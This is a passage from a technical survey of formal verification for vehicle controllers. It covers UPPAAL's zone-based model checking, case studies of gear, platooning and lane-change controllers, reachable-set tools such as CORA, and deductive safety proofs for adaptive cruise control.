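In the repair Bengtsson and Yi describe, the algorithm splits a zone along each difference constraint in the model before extrapolating, so that every piece lies entirely on one side of each constraint. It then extrapolates each piece separately and removes any values this added on the other side of a constraint. In the example, the zone in S2 splits into three pieces, and none of them enables the last edge. This is consistent with Bouyer's theorem, which concerns operators that return a single zone. However, splitting can greatly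 increase the number of zones.

Reynier (2007) reports in *Diagonal constraints handled efficiently in UPPAAL* that UPPAAL then removed difference constraints during the search. The *Options Menu* lists a separate extrapolation, Difference, which UPPAAL selects automatically when the model or query contains difference constraints.

### Lower and upper bounds

Extrapolation with one constant per clock keeps more detail than necessary. Srivathsan considers a location after which the only relevant guards are x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 3. A state with x = 0.5 and y = 1.5 can do everything a state with x = 1 and y = 1 can do, since its x stays below 2 longer and its y reaches 3 sooner. The search can therefore ignore the second state once it has explored the first.

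Lower/upper-bound extrapolation keeps two constants for each clock: L, the largest constant in a guard that sets a minimum value for the clock, and U, the largest in a guard that sets a maximum. It deletes an upper bound on the clock if the bound exceeds L, because larger values would not satisfy any additional guards. It weakens a lower bound if the bound exceeds U.

Suppose the braking car has another clock, z, that no edge resets, and an edge from Cruise with the guard z ≤ 1000 lets a passenger cancel the trip during the first 100 s. If we consider only x and z, the search with a single constant stores 202 zones for Cruise: one each for z − x = 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 1000, and one for all larger differences. With separate constants, z has no L, so the first zone becomes z ≥ x. This zone contains all the later ones, so the search stores only one.

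The *Options Menu* states that UPPAAL uses this method for reachability unless the query involves deadlocks or there are difference constraints. Queries about entire runs, such as `E[] p`, are harder. An infinite run must eventually repeat a symbolic state, and inclusion doesn't prove that a run can do so. Suppose each lap of a course adds 5 to a clock y, and starting another lap requires y ≤ 20. The car has to stop after a few laps, but the zone after one lap, y ≥ 5, lies inside the starting zone, y ≥ 0, so inclusion would wrongly suggest that the car can drive forever.

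Bouyer and colleagues explain that, to check whether a run can visit a location infinitely often, the search must replace inclusion with equality or use inclusion only in restricted ways. Experiments have shown that these changes make the search explore substantially more zones. UPPAAL's developers enabled lower/upper-bound extrapolation for these queries in November 2012, after Guangyuan Li proved it correct. That month, they also sped up some matrix operations for models with many clocks.

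### Zone algorithms up to 2026

Later research has mostly left zones as they are and improved the test for discarding them. The search drops a new zone if, for each of its states, an already stored zone contains a state that can imitate it, a relation called simulation. The simulation based on L and U covers more states than the corresponding extrapolation, because extrapolation must return a zone, and the set of all states that a zone can imitate need not be one. In *Better Abstractions for Timed Automata*, Herbreteau, Srivathsan and Walukiewicz use this set without storing it. Their test takes no longer than ordinary inclusion, because the algorithm can detect any failure by checking two clocks at a time.

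Simulations provide another way to handle guards on clock differences. *Reachability in timed automata with diagonal constraints* (Gastin, Mukherjee and Srivathsan, 2018) extended the relation to such guards, and *Fast algorithms for handling diagonal constraints in timed automata* (2019), by the same researchers, gave a faster method. On Bouyer's four-clock automaton, the search now stops at the second zone after the loop and correctly finds the last location unreachable. The simulation test is NP-complete for models with such guards, so it can take exponential time in the worst case, but Bouyer and colleagues report that heuristics make it fast in practice.

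The open-source model checker TChecker implements many of these algorithms, and a companion program translates part of UPPAAL's input language for it. An engineer can therefore check some models with two independently written tools, which is useful because model checkers contain bugs. In June 2003, for example, UPPAAL's developers fixed an error in the matrix library that had caused wrong answers to liveness queries.

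*A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) still describes zone graphs as the approach of most current tools for timed automata. Other recent papers apply zones to new kinds of questions:

- *TEMPORA* (2025) checks requirements with time limits, which can also refer to the past. It translates each "until" in a requirement into an automaton with two states instead of three, which reduces the number of zones from 3^O(n) to 2^O(n) for a requirement of size n.
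- *A Zone-Based Algorithm for Timed Parity Games* (2025) uses zones for games between a controller and an opponent.
- *Execution-Time Opacity Logic* (2026) concerns whether an observer can infer a secret from a program's total running time. Its algorithm extrapolates the ordinary clocks but keeps the clock for total time exact, so it needs a time limit to keep the zone graph finite.

### Settings that make answers approximate

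With its default settings, UPPAAL gives exact answers about a timed automaton. Some settings and model features change this:

| Setting or feature | Effect on the search | Conclusive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over Approximation | includes impossible states | `A[]` yes, `E<>` no |
| Under Approximation | may miss states | `A[]` no, `E<>` yes |
| Extrapolation coarser than the automatic choice | may include impossible states | `A[]` yes, `E<>` no |
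| Stopwatches in the model | may include impossible states | `A[]` yes, `E<>` no |
| Extrapolation set to None | exact, but may never finish | all, if it finishes |

UPPAAL's Over Approximation option merges zones. If y can lie between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5, the merged zone contains every value from 0 to 5, so a guard requiring y = 2 appears satisfiable. Stopwatches also lead to over-approximation, because a difference bound matrix cannot express all the constraints they create. The Under Approximation option uses a hash table, and a larger table lets the search cover more of the state space. Compact storage and the options for storing fewer states affect only time and memory.

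Integer variables carry a different risk because UPPAAL restricts them by default to values from −32,768 to 32,767. The tool aborts the verification if an assignment goes outside this range, but until December 2005 it silently discarded the affected states. If a model measured position in millimetres, the tool could have discarded every state beyond about 33 m, including any collisions there, and still reported that a safety property held.

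### Where the explosion comes from

Zones merge clock values, but the search still lists every reachable combination of locations and integer values separately. Bouyer and colleagues report from their experiments that each combination usually has few zones, and that the number of combinations is the main bottleneck.

Integers that represent motion make this much worse. A vehicle on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, with 8 headings and 11 speeds, has 220,000 combinations of these values. Two such vehicles have about 48 billion, not counting clocks or controller locations. Only the reachable combinations matter, but that may be most of them if the vehicles move freely. Halving the cell size multiplies the count by 4 for one vehicle and by 16 for two.

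The order of independent events is another cause. Suppose cars A and B pass separate sensors, and each resets its own clock, x for A and y for B, as it passes. Both cars end up in the same locations in either order, but the zone has x ≥ y if A passed first and y ≥ x if B did. Neither zone lies inside the other, so the search may have to explore both. Ten cars can pass their sensors in 3,628,800 different orders. In February 2008, UPPAAL's developers added a way to merge matrices during the search, which can help when the union of two zones is itself a zone.

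For systems without clocks, partial-order reduction avoids much of this work. If two events are independent, both orders lead to the same state, so the search needs to follow only one. When the events reset clocks, the two orders can lead to different zones, because the zones record which event came first. Researchers have tried giving each component its own local time so that the order of independent events does not affect the zone. Srivathsan reports that no finite simulation exists for this local-time version in general, and in 2022 knew of no tool that had successfully used partial-order reduction for timed automata.

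The number of components alone is a poor guide to how hard a model is to check. Srivathsan mentions a model with 140 components and 420 clocks that a zone-based search handled. Bouyer and colleagues describe robot-motion models with only three clocks, but a zone-based tool could not handle the larger instances because they had too many discrete states. For such models they suggest combining zones with compact formulas for the discrete part. The model checker nuXmv already offers an alternative based on logical formulas, which they consider powerful for timed automata with large discrete state spaces.

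### Symmetry reduction

Interchangeable components can reduce the search further. If three identical cars are in three different situations, the answer to a collision query doesn't depend on which car is in which, so the search can explore one of the 3! = 6 arrangements and ignore the rest. With five cars, this could reduce the number of states by a factor of up to 120.

UPPAAL has offered symmetry reduction since March 2006. The modeller numbers the cars with a scalar set, a type whose values the model can assign and test for equality but cannot order or add. The model can therefore store a speed for each car, but it cannot give priority to the car with the lower number. The ego vehicle must stay outside the set if its controller differs from those of the other cars.

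UPPAAL does not apply the reduction to `E[]` queries, such as `E[] not collision`, or when the user requests a trace. It can apply the reduction to `A[] not collision`, so an engineer can check that safety query first with traces switched off. If the property does not hold, the engineer has to run the search again without the reduction to find out how the collision happens.

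## 1998 onward: vehicle controllers checked as timed automata

To check a vehicle with the zone search, an engineer has to describe it using only clocks and integers. Since the late 1990s engineers have done this in two ways. Some replace each physical action with the time it takes, so that engaging a gear becomes a wait of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Others keep the vehicles' positions but restrict them to whole numbers, usually points on a grid.

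### Actions reduced to durations

*Formal Design and Analysis of a Gear Controller* (Lindahl, Pettersson and Yi, 1998) describes a prototype that the Swedish company Mecel developed with Uppsala University. To change gear, the controller has the engine reduce the torque in the transmission to zero and then releases the old gear. The engine then matches its speed to that of the wheels, and the controller sets the new gear and restores the torque. If the engine can't reach zero torque or the right speed in time, the controller uses the clutch.

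The model has five automata: the controller, its interface, the gearbox, the clutch and the engine. It contains no values for torque or speed. The gearbox takes 100 to 200 ms to release a gear and 100 to 300 ms to set one, and the clutch takes 100 to 150 ms to open or close.

Mecel required a gear change to finish within 1.5 seconds, and within 1 second under normal conditions. This is a bounded response property: whenever one event happens, another must follow within a fixed time. UPPAAL could only check reachability at the time, so Lindahl and colleagues added a clock c and a Boolean variable v to the model:

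1. When a gear change starts and v is false, the automaton sets v to true and resets c.
2. When the gear change is complete, the automaton sets v to false.
3. The query `A[] v imply c <= 1000` then checks the 1-second limit.

If a gear change could take longer than a second, some run would reach a state with v true and c above 1000. The query detects this only if time can always advance, which Lindahl and colleagues assume. In a model that freezes, like the braking car with the mistyped guard, c would never pass 1000, and the query would return yes even though the gear change never finished.

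UPPAAL checked 46 properties of the gear controller in 2.99 seconds on a 75 MHz Pentium. Without failures, a gear change takes at most 900 ms, since the property holds for a limit of 900 ms and fails for 899. The model's time limits add up to the same total, with 250 ms to reach zero torque, 200 to release the old gear, 150 to match the speed and 300 to set the new gear. If the engine fails to match the speed, the limit rises to 1,205 ms. Lindahl and colleagues used the tool while designing the controller and don't report any specific fault it found.

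Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, also reduced motion to durations. In a platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically, about 5 m apart. Each vehicle has a decision-making program, called an agent, that acts on explicit beliefs and goals. For certification, Kamali and colleagues wanted to verify the agent's actual code instead of a model of it. The model checker AJPF can do this, but it doesn't support timing and is too slow for a whole platoon. They therefore split the problem in two:

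- **Decisions.** AJPF checked the code of a single agent in surroundings without timing, where a message may take any length of time to arrive. For example, it verified that a vehicle never starts changing lanes to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. This took around 12 hours.
- **Timing.** UPPAAL checked a leader and three followers, with each agent reduced to its inputs and outputs. A lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds and adjusting a gap takes 5 to 15. UPPAAL verified, among other things, that the leader agrees only after another vehicle has made room. The queries took less than 3 seconds.

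Without timing, the model of an agent's surroundings allows at least every behaviour that is possible with timing, so the safety properties that AJPF proved also hold with timing. Splitting the verification works because no requirement combines the agent's beliefs with timing, as "the vehicle believes within 5 seconds that it may join" would.

Kamali and colleagues wrote the UPPAAL model by hand and tested whether it matched the code by checking the model's properties on the code. They had to leave out the procedures for late messages because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. These procedures would keep the platoon safe during a short delay and dissolve it after a long one. The verified code therefore doesn't cover communication failures, when a platoon may be most at risk.

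The platoon model also doesn't represent vehicle positions, so a gap counts as open once the opening action finishes. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) adds space to the verification, alongside decisions and time.

### Positions on a grid

A model of a vehicle that steers around obstacles must represent the vehicle's position. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Wheel Loader by Model Checking*, Gu, Marinescu and colleagues placed a driverless wheel loader on a grid. The loader travels between a stone pile and a crusher, moves along the edges or diagonals of the cells, and detects obstacles up to three cells away.

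The model includes simplified versions of two navigation algorithms. A* plans the initial route, and the other algorithm computes forces that pull the loader towards its goal and push it away from obstacles. These forces would normally be real numbers, but the model rounds them to integers and moves the loader when a force passes a threshold.

The model has 12 automata, 23 clocks and 61 functions. With one obstacle moving along a fixed path, UPPAAL explored 125,941 states in 6.3 seconds and found that the loader and the obstacle never occupy the same point. It explored 590,326 states in 36.6 seconds to show that the loader always completes a round trip within 2,200 time units. Gu and colleagues also simulated two failures, a lost obstacle report and a lost position message, and verified that the loader switches to its safety mode within 20 and 15 time units, respectively.

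When the obstacle could move freely, UPPAAL found a run in which the loader and the obstacle collide. It also found a livelock, in which the two move back and forth on the same line forever without making progress, because no sideways force turns the loader away. The earlier answers were correct for an obstacle on that one path, but the earlier model under-approximated what obstacles can do.

The collision query also compares only grid points. If the loader and the obstacle crossed the same cell along its two diagonals, they would never share a grid point, so the query would not detect the collision.

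### Message delays between cars

In *VerifCar*, Arcile, Devillers and Klaudel (2019) used a finer grid, with points 0.1 m apart along the road, to study cars that broadcast their planned lane changes. In their first scenario, three cars drive along 500 m of motorway where a third lane merges. Each car chooses its acceleration and direction ten times a second. In the model, sensors are perfect and cars are rectangles that slide sideways without turning. The exact arrival time of each message can vary, so a car may decide just before a message arrives and act on outdated information.

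To measure danger, Arcile and colleagues used the time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. Every run has a lowest value, and they used repeated queries to find the range of these values over all runs:

| Message delay | Lowest time to collision, cars A and B | Lowest time to collision, cars B and C | Time to explore all states |
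|---|---|---|---|
| always 40 ms | 2.90 s | no collision course | 4 s |
| 30 to 40 ms | 1.03 to 2.90 s | 1.50 s to no collision course | 11 s |
| 0 to 90 ms | 1.03 to 2.90 s | 1.50 s to no collision course | 53 s |

A simulation with a fixed 40 ms delay would have missed the runs in which A and B come within 1.03 seconds of a collision.

Arcile and colleagues then disabled one radio at a time. When car B could not receive messages, it collided with car A in every run. Increasing the lateral safety distance in the cars' decision algorithm from 0.5 m to 1 m prevented this. When B could not send messages, it collided with car C in some runs, and preventing this required a distance of 1.6 m. At that distance, neither B nor C could overtake the slow car A.

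In a second scenario, faster cars could ask slower ones to delay a lane change. This led to a collision in some runs with one set of initial clock offsets, but in no runs with another.

Doubling how often the cars make decisions, to 20 times a second, increased one search from 6.3 minutes to more than 8 hours. Rounding also limits what the results prove, because it can shift a car's position by up to 0.5 m each second. These errors may partly cancel, but over the 13 seconds or so that the cars spend on this stretch of road, they could add up to as much as 6.5 m, more than the length of a typical car.

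### Lane changes at constant speed

In 2011, Martin Hilscher, Sven Linker, Ernst-Rüdiger Olderog and Anders Ravn introduced multi-lane spatial logic, which separates questions about space on the road from the physics of driving. A car's reservation is the space it occupies. The car can also claim space it wants in a neighbouring lane, which works like a turn signal. The logic describes a stretch of road by dividing it into pieces. For example, one formula is true if there is free space directly in front of the ego vehicle's reservation. The safety condition is that no other car's reservation overlaps the ego vehicle's.

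The lane-change controller first claims space in a neighbouring lane. If the claim overlaps another car's claim or reservation, the controller withdraws it. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation, keeps both lanes reserved during the manoeuvre and then gives up the old lane.

The four researchers proved by hand that this controller is safe. Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, translated it into a UPPAAL model with three cars and four lanes. All the cars drive at the same constant speed, so the distances between them along the road never change. UPPAAL confirmed in less than 4 seconds that reservations never overlap, but it also found two livelocks:

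- Cars A and B can claim the same lane, withdraw and claim it again endlessly without any time passing, so the third car never gets to act. Schwammberger fixed this by making a car wait for a set time after each claim.
- Even when time passes, A and B can keep blocking each other's claims. In the corrected controller, a car waits between 1 and 4 time units after a failed claim before it tries again.

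The safety proof could not have revealed either fault, because cars that never change lanes satisfy the safety condition. After the corrections, UPPAAL verified that A and B don't block each other permanently, taking less than 2.7 seconds per query, but one of them may still succeed far more often than the other.

Schwammberger tried up to 16 lanes, and each additional lane added only about 50 ms. Additional cars increased the running time much more. With four cars, one of the liveness queries took 1,025 seconds, and with five it did not finish within a day.

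### Searching for plans

A model checker can also produce driving plans. The engineer has it check the claim that no suitable run exists, and any counterexample is a plan. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) built a small model checker for this purpose into a robot's control program.

An earlier system had used the general-purpose model checker SPIN to plan overtaking manoeuvres for a simulated car. The search took around 20 ms, but compiling the model and exchanging data with the simulator brought the total to about 3 seconds. The built-in checker needs no compilation. It takes a snapshot of the robot's surroundings and searches for a sequence of simple manoeuvres that avoids the obstacles. The robot can therefore plan its way out of a cul-de-sac, where a robot that plans only one step ahead can get stuck.

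Chandler and colleagues assume that the surroundings are static and that errors in sensing and movement stay within set limits. Their method finds a plan by checking whether one exists for a snapshot of the surroundings, so the plan doesn't guarantee safety if an obstacle starts to move.

Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, search for plans on a highway grid. "Hybrid" here refers to hybrid logic, in which formulas can name particular points, not to hybrid automata or differential equations. The names stand for vehicles' grid positions. For example, one formula states that at every step the cell named SV, which holds the subject vehicle, doesn't contain the other vehicle, POV.

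The basic algorithm generates every possible sequence of positions up to a chosen length and keeps those that satisfy the formula. For two cars on a grid of 5 by 3 cells, there are 15⁸, or about 2.6 billion, sequences of length four. In most of them, cars jump across the grid. A faster algorithm uses assumptions about how cars move. If each car can only stay where it is or advance by one cell, at most 225 × 4³ = 14,400 sequences remain.

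In a test with one car following another along a lane of 18 cells, only the faster algorithm finished within the 10-minute limit, taking 20.5 seconds. Tulcan and colleagues recommend the method for offline work such as generating test cases. The method covers only sequences up to the chosen length, so it can miss longer unsafe ones.

### Why engineers accept the simplification

Engineers who use these methods argue that many faults lie in a vehicle's logic and timing. Arcile, Devillers and Klaudel (2020) argue in *VerifCar*, a short summary of their framework, that simulation is especially likely to miss runs when cars exchange messages with varying delays. Kamali and colleagues concentrate on decision-making because they consider speed and steering control a standard engineering problem with its own mathematical methods. Tulcan and colleagues argue that in highway planning, lanes and the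 order of the cars matter before exact coordinates do.

Exhaustive search gives definite answers. It found two livelocks in the lane-change controller that a hand-written safety proof had missed, and it showed that a 10 ms variation in message delay was enough to create a close call between two cars.

But a single physical constant can determine whether a definite answer about the model means that real cars won't collide. In the lane-change model, that constant is the size of a car, which includes its braking distance as well as its length. Schwammberger sets it to 5 for every car, so car B, which starts at position 12, takes up the space from 12 to 17. Car E starts at position 40.

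Suppose that the unit is a metre and that each car is 4 m long. A size of 5 then leaves only 1 m for stopping. The braking car from the earlier sections needs 18 m to stop from 10 m/s, including its response time, and 34.5 m from 15 m/s. The size of B should therefore be:

| Basis for the size | Size | Space that B takes up | Overlap with E if both use the same lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| value in the model | 5 m | 12 to 17 m | no |
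| stopping from 10 m/s | 22 m | 12 to 34 m | no |
| stopping from 15 m/s | 38.5 m | 12 to 50.5 m | yes |

The controller compares the intervals it receives, so it keeps reservations apart in all three cases, and the safety query returns yes each time. But with a size of 5, the controller would allow another car to move into the lane just over 1 m in front of B. If that car stopped suddenly, B would hit it at 10 m/s. UPPAAL cannot detect that the constant is too small, because no car in the model ever brakes.

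## 2005 to 2026: enclosing continuous motion and proving it safe

In the lane-change model, someone had to choose each car's stopping distance, but it can be derived if the model includes the differential equation for braking. Two methods keep such equations and still cover every run of the model. Reachability analysis computes a set that encloses all the states the vehicle can enter. Deductive verification proves the safety property by logical reasoning.

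### One step of a reachable-set computation

Reachability analysis advances in short time steps. Take the braking car at the moment its brakes engage. Its speed is 10 m/s, and since the response takes 1 to 8 units of 0.1 s, it is between 1 and 8 m past the point where it was when the obstacle appeared. With a step of 0.2 s, the computation goes as follows:

1. **Propagate.** After 0.2 s the speed is 9 m/s and the position lies between 2.9 and 9.9 m.
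2. **Connect.** The tool takes the convex hull of the starting set and the end set, which contains every straight line between them.
3. **Enlarge.** The car's real path bends away from the straight line as the car slows, by at most 2.5 cm. The tool widens the hull by that amount, so that it covers every moment of the step and not only the two ends.
4. **Check.** If the widened set overlaps the unsafe states, the tool stops and returns "unsafe".
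5. **Jump.** If the set overlaps a guard, the tool intersects the two, applies the resets on the edge and continues in the new location as well.
6. **Repeat** from the end set.

The car stops after ten steps, when the enclosure extends to 18.025 m, although the exact stopping point is 18 m. The analysis therefore gives a false alarm for an obstacle at 18.01 m, reporting "unsafe". Halving the time step reduces the overestimate to about 0.6 cm and proves that the car stops in time, but takes twice as many steps.

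The computation represents uncertain quantities as intervals. If the brakes can decelerate the car at anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the possible stopping positions range from 11 to 20.5 m. This covers the wet-road case that the original model left out.

Because the sets over-approximate the motion, a "safe" verdict is sound, but only for the period examined.

### How enclosures grow

Some over-approximation carries over from one step to the next, which specialists call the wrapping effect. Suppose a tool stores sets as upright boxes and the motion turns a square by 45 degrees in each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

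Many tools avoid it by using zonotopes, shapes built by adding line segments in different directions to a centre point. A parallelogram is a zonotope with two segments. Turning or stretching a zonotope gives another zonotope, with no error. But each new source of uncertainty adds segments, so the tool occasionally has to merge some, which enlarges the set a little.

Turning vehicles cause a further problem, because their equations contain sines and cosines. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, replace the equations in each step with a linear approximation and add a bound on its error. The bound and the reachable set depend on each other, so the algorithm guesses the bound by enlarging the previous step's error set by a factor of 1.8. It then computes the reachable set with that guess and checks that the actual error fits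 inside. If it doesn't fit, the algorithm returns "unsafe" even though it hasn't found a collision.

How much an enclosure grows depends heavily on the tool and its settings. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for nonlinear systems from the tenth ARCH competition, an annual event that compares verification tools without ranking them. Four tools enclosed the same true set for a seven-variable model of enzyme activity. For the largest starting set, the final width of one variable was 0.031 with JuliaReach, 0.060 with CORA, 0.21 with Ariadne and 2.07 with DynIbex. For a pair of coupled oscillators, CORA's developers had to split the starting set into 13 pieces and add two artificial guards to keep the reachable set from growing uncontrollably.

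### Guards

A set takes time to cross a guard. In the braking car, the edge from React to Brake is open for 0.2 s, so with steps of 0.01 s, about 20 consecutive sets overlap the guard. Following each one separately would require 20 computations in Brake, and 400 after another such edge. Most tools therefore enclose all the overlapping sets in one larger set and continue from it. The larger set can include states that no run reaches, because it can combine the position from one moment with the speed from another.

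Both choices require considerable computation. In one ARCH benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a station and may abort at any time between minutes 120 and 150. Ariadne could not finish the benchmark because it could not recombine the many branches this guard produced. CORA took 37 s, JuliaReach 61 s and DynIbex 141 s.

Guards that depend only on a clock are much easier to handle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's results for linear differential equations, including a model of an electric car brake whose controller samples every 0.1 ms. The model makes 1,001 jumps in 0.1 s of simulated time. JuliaReach, using a method made for timed jumps, verified it in 0.1 s, and CORA took 22.66 s. If the sampling times vary slightly, the verification times rise only to 0.17 s and 32.07 s.

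Researchers have also looked for sets that make merging unnecessary. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) describes a single set that can represent exponentially many convex sets while its description grows only linearly. The results are exact, but only for discrete-time models, so they do not cover the motion between time steps. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) represents the reachable set for the whole time horizon as one set, which the tool can intersect with a guard in one operation.

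### From HyTech to CORA

The best-known tools differ in the equations they accept and the sets they compute with:

| Tool | Introduced | Motion | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyTech | mid-1990s | rates of change between constant bounds | polyhedra |
| PHAVer | 2005 | the same, and linear differential equations through such bounds | polyhedra |
| SpaceEx | 2011 | linear differential equations with uncertain inputs | mainly polyhedra whose faces point in directions chosen beforehand |
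| Flow* | 2013 | nonlinear differential equations | Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an error interval |
| CORA | 2015 | linear and nonlinear differential equations, uncertain parameters | zonotopes, Taylor models, polytopes and others |

HyTech can handle the train that approaches the crossing at 30 to 50 m/s, because the bounds on its speed are constant. For a car that brakes or turns, the modeller would have to divide the state space into regions by hand and find bounds for each. PHAVer does this automatically for linear equations. It also calculates with integers of unlimited size, which prevents the overflow errors that occurred in HyTech.

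SpaceEx computes only how far the reachable set extends in each of a fixed list of directions. This is less exact than computing with polyhedra directly, but it made models with more than a hundred variables feasible. The equations for a turning car are nonlinear, so of the five tools, Flow* and CORA fit them best. CORA can also analyse neural-network controllers. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on it and three other tools in a separate competition category with 12 benchmarks.

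### A car and a platoon in the 2026 competition

The competition's car benchmark comes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. The tool has to show that a car following a planned path past other road users never collides, never leaves the road and never needs more steering or acceleration than it can produce. The model has five variables for the car (steering angle, heading, speed and two for position) and five more for the planned path.

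Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, used the same benchmark a year earlier. The times below cover the reachable set but not the collision check that follows it:

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 168 s | 32 s |
| CORA | 150 s | 152 s |
| DynIbex | 357 s | 573 s |

All three tools verified the scenario in both years, and in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner (2026) judged the results of all three repeatable. Three other tools gave no result in 2026. Ariadne could not yet combine disturbances with inputs that change in steps, PRoTECT accepts only polynomial equations, and KeYmaera X failed because of a bug its developers introduced while porting it to a new version of its programming language.

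JuliaReach's time is not quite comparable with the others. The benchmark lets disturbances such as a push on the car change at any moment, but JuliaReach treats each disturbance as an unknown constant, so its result doesn't cover a push that changes direction halfway. The benchmark also assumes that the car's sensors measure its position to within 2 mm, whereas Althoff and Dolan allowed for an error of 6 cm in their road tests.

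A second benchmark, in the linear category, has a platoon of three vehicles that can lose radio contact. The tool has to prove a limit on how far any gap can fall below its target. When contact could fail and return at any time within 20 s, CORA proved a limit of 50 m in 7.77 s and 42 m in 25.02 s, while JuliaReach took 22.01 s and 180 s. Both tools avoided the guards by rewriting the two modes as one continuous system with uncertain parameters.

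CORA also proved, in 162 s, that the 50 m limit holds for unlimited time in a version where the timing of the failures is restricted. It enlarged the reachable set at 50 s by 1% and kept computing until a later set lay entirely inside the enlarged one. After that, the vehicles can only enter states that the computation has already covered. The method works only if the reachable set stops growing, so it would not work for a variable such as the distance a car has travelled.

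### Checking a plan while the car is driving

Engineers can't check every traffic situation in advance, so in Althoff and Dolan's method the car's computer checks each plan during the drive, just before the car carries it out. Every plan ends with a braking manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop in a safe place. The car follows its old plan while the computer checks a new one, and switches only if the new plan passes. If no new plan passes in time, the car completes the old plan and stops. Wrongly rejecting a safe plan can therefore make the car stop unnecessarily, but doesn't endanger it.

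The model of the car has seven variables, including sideways slip and rate of turning, and covers the steering controller, sensor errors and uneven road. In a hard evasive manoeuvre, a car can stray more than a metre from its planned path. A fixed safety margin around the path would be simpler, but one wide enough to cover this would stop the car from passing slowly between parked cars.

For other road users, Althoff and Dolan compute every position they could occupy under these assumptions:

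- the car's sensors detect everyone who matters;
- nobody accelerates or brakes harder than a physical limit, set at 7 m/s² in the tests;
- drivers don't accelerate beyond a chosen maximum speed, set 20% above the speed limit;
- drivers don't reverse, leave the road or enter a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

If the sensors detect that someone has broken a traffic rule, the system stops assuming that this person obeys it. Dropping an assumption only enlarges the set of positions the person could reach, so the result stays sound. The system guarantees that the automated car won't cause a collision, but another driver can still run into it from behind.

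Althoff and Dolan tested the method on a Cadillac SRX at a former steel site in Pittsburgh. The car made 27 double lane changes at 7.5 m/s around a virtual obstacle, with virtual traffic. The manoeuvre was safe with an oncoming car 110 to 120 m away but not at 85 to 95 m, where the fallback was to stop behind the obstacle. In a third scenario, the oncoming car left its lane after 5.9 s, and the computation showed that the automated car could stop before the other car might reach it.

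Checking the 7.5 s manoeuvre took 4.2 s on a laptop with a 1.6 GHz processor. At the test speed the car travels 31.5 m in those 4.2 s, so each new plan has to branch off from the old one well ahead of the car. Althoff and Dolan estimate that an emergency, such as a child stepping into the street, would require a result within about 0.1 s. They planned to store verified evasive manoeuvres in a database for such cases.

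Heß, Althoff and Sattel computed reachable sets in advance for short pieces of motion and linked the pieces in an automaton, so that a plan made of them needs much less computation on the road. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, returned to checking every plan during the drive and designed their framework to fit into existing planning software.

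### Proving a cruise controller safe

A deductive proof uses an invariant instead of computing reachable sets. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that no permitted action or motion can break. If it rules out collisions, the system is safe for as long as it runs.

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, used this method for cars that keep their distance automatically. Consider a follower at position x_f with speed v_f, and a leader at x_l with speed v_l. Every car can brake at b or more, and none can brake harder than B. The invariant is that neither car drives backwards, that the follower is behind the leader, and that

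x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

The left side is where the follower would stop with the weakest permitted emergency braking, and the right side is where the leader would stop with the strongest. This means the cars would not collide if both braked now.

The controller needs a stricter condition, because it may take up to ε seconds to react. In the worst case, the follower accelerates at its maximum rate A during that time, while the leader brakes. The follower then covers an extra εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v_f + Aε, from which it needs longer to stop. Adding both effects gives the condition under which the follower may choose any acceleration:

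x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

If the condition fails, the follower has to brake, or stay stopped if it already is. The braking car from earlier, with v_f = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and a worst-case response of 0.8 s, needs 10 + 8 = 18 m to a stationary obstacle if A = 0, as before. If the car can also accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response time, it needs 22.1 m. That distance falls to 15.8 m behind a leader also driving at 10 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s².

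Loos and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to check that the invariant still holds after any controller choice and up to ε seconds of motion. The proof leaves A, b, B and ε as symbols, so it covers all their values, along with every starting position that satisfies the invariant. A reachable-set computation has to be rerun whenever one of these values falls outside the interval it used.

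The proof also covers any number of cars and lanes, which no search through a model with a fixed number of cars can do. It extends this far because each car only has to stay safely behind the one directly ahead. Suppose car 1 is safely behind car 2, and car 2 is safely behind car 3. Car 1 would stop short of the point where car 2 stops with the strongest braking. With the weakest braking, car 2 would stop at or beyond that point, but still short of where car 3 stops. Car 1 would therefore also stop short of where car 3 stops, and the same argument continues along the lane. Cars may also change lanes, provided that the invariant holds between the arriving car and its new neighbours.

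This generality depends on a simple model in which lanes are straight, cars have no length, sensors are exact, and a chosen acceleration takes effect immediately. Adding a car's length to its position would account for length, and Loos and colleagues list curved lanes and inaccurate sensors as future work. Althoff and Dolan object that such a proof assumes that every vehicle is automated. This is true of the highway proof, where a human driver could cut in too closely, but not of the two-car proof, where a person could drive the lead car because it may do anything within its physical limits.

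Their other objection is that theorem proving needs human help and so can't run during a drive. But once the proof is done, the car only has to evaluate one inequality at each sensor reading, which takes far less time than computing a reachable set.

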